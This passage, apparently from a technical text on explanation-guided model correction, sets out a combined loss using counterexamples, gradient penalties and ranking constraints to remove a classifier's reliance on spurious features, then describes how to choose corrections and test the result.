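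In their 2022 benchmark, Friedrich and colleagues suggested combining a penalty with counterexamples because counterexamples had performed poorly with incomplete masks. Their 2023 tests of such combinations used complete masks, so they did not cover incomplete masks, where the suggestion seems most promising.

### A combined loss

For a differentiable classifier with score f and labels of +1 or −1, one can combine the main corrections by minimising

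Σₙ ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)
+ α Σₙₖ ℓ(f(x̄ₙₖ), yₙ)
+ λ Σₙ ‖Aₙ ⊙ ∇ₓf(xₙ)‖²
+ κ Σₙⱼ max(0, μ − yₙ[f(xₙ) − f(vₙⱼ)])
+ β‖θ‖².

The terms are, in order:

- the ordinary loss ℓ on the training examples;
- the same loss on the counterexamples x̄ₙₖ;
- the gradient penalty, with the annotation mask Aₙ;
- the ranking loss on the contrast examples vₙⱼ;
- weight decay.

Setting α, λ or κ to zero removes the corresponding correction. For a linear model, one can also subtract a reward C₂(wⱼ − wₖ) from the loss for each ranked pair of features. Heo and colleagues used a loss of this form, but without the contrast term and with the most harmful alteration instead of fixed counterexamples.

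Because the counterexamples have their own weight, α, a few corrections can have a large influence without the algorithm copying them many times. This helps with feedback forgetting, although too large an α can cause overcorrection. Trying three values each for α, λ, κ and μ would take 81 training runs, so adding one correction at a time is more practical.

### Choosing the parts

The choice of methods depends mainly on how much access the developer has to the model.

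| Access | Explainer for people | Correction to try first | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| training data and outputs only | LIME | counterexamples | more varied alterations |
| weights of a linear model | the weights | a weight fixed at zero | contrast constraints or rankings for the relevant features |
| gradients | LIME or input gradients | counterexamples if the feature is easy to alter, otherwise a gradient penalty | whichever of the two is missing |
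| internal activations | examples that activate a direction or unit | a penalty on a direction, for instance for a colour cast | counterexamples |

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside examples for tuning and for a final test, and make copies of both in which the spurious feature has changed.
2. Train the model without a correction and measure how much accuracy falls on the altered tuning copies.
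3. Add the correction that suits the available access, and choose its strength on those copies.
4. Add a second correction if errors remain, and keep it only if accuracy on the altered copies improves without too large a loss on the unaltered ones.
5. Explain the new model's predictions, look for stand-ins, and run the final test once.

Making the altered copies requires the same ability to edit the feature as making counterexamples. But a developer needs far fewer altered copies, so they may be able to make them by hand or collect new examples even when editing the whole training set is impractical.

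### Checking the result

The final test should include alterations that training did not use. In the shared example, if (1, −2) was a counterexample in training, testing on it again reveals little. The point (1, −10) tests whether a small spurious weight remains, and (1, 10) tests whether the weight has become negative. For images, the test can compare accuracy with the original patch, a random patch and a patch typical of another class. If the model ignores the patch, all three accuracies should be about the same.

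Altering an image can also reduce accuracy just because the result is unlike the training images. Heo and colleagues therefore tested the plant classifiers with both a uniform background and background noise of different strengths, and the results agreed.

If nobody can replace the spurious feature convincingly, adding noise provides a rougher check. On Salient ImageNet, Heo and colleagues used a score that compares a model's sensitivity to noise in the relevant and spurious regions, where a higher score means less dependence on the spurious region. Without a correction, the score was 47.9 and ordinary accuracy was 96.4%. The score and accuracy were 52.5 and 88.3% with the gradient penalty, 58.7 and 93.8% with altered inputs, and 65.0 and 94.6% with both. The combination therefore reduced dependence on the spurious regions the most and lowered accuracy less than either correction alone.
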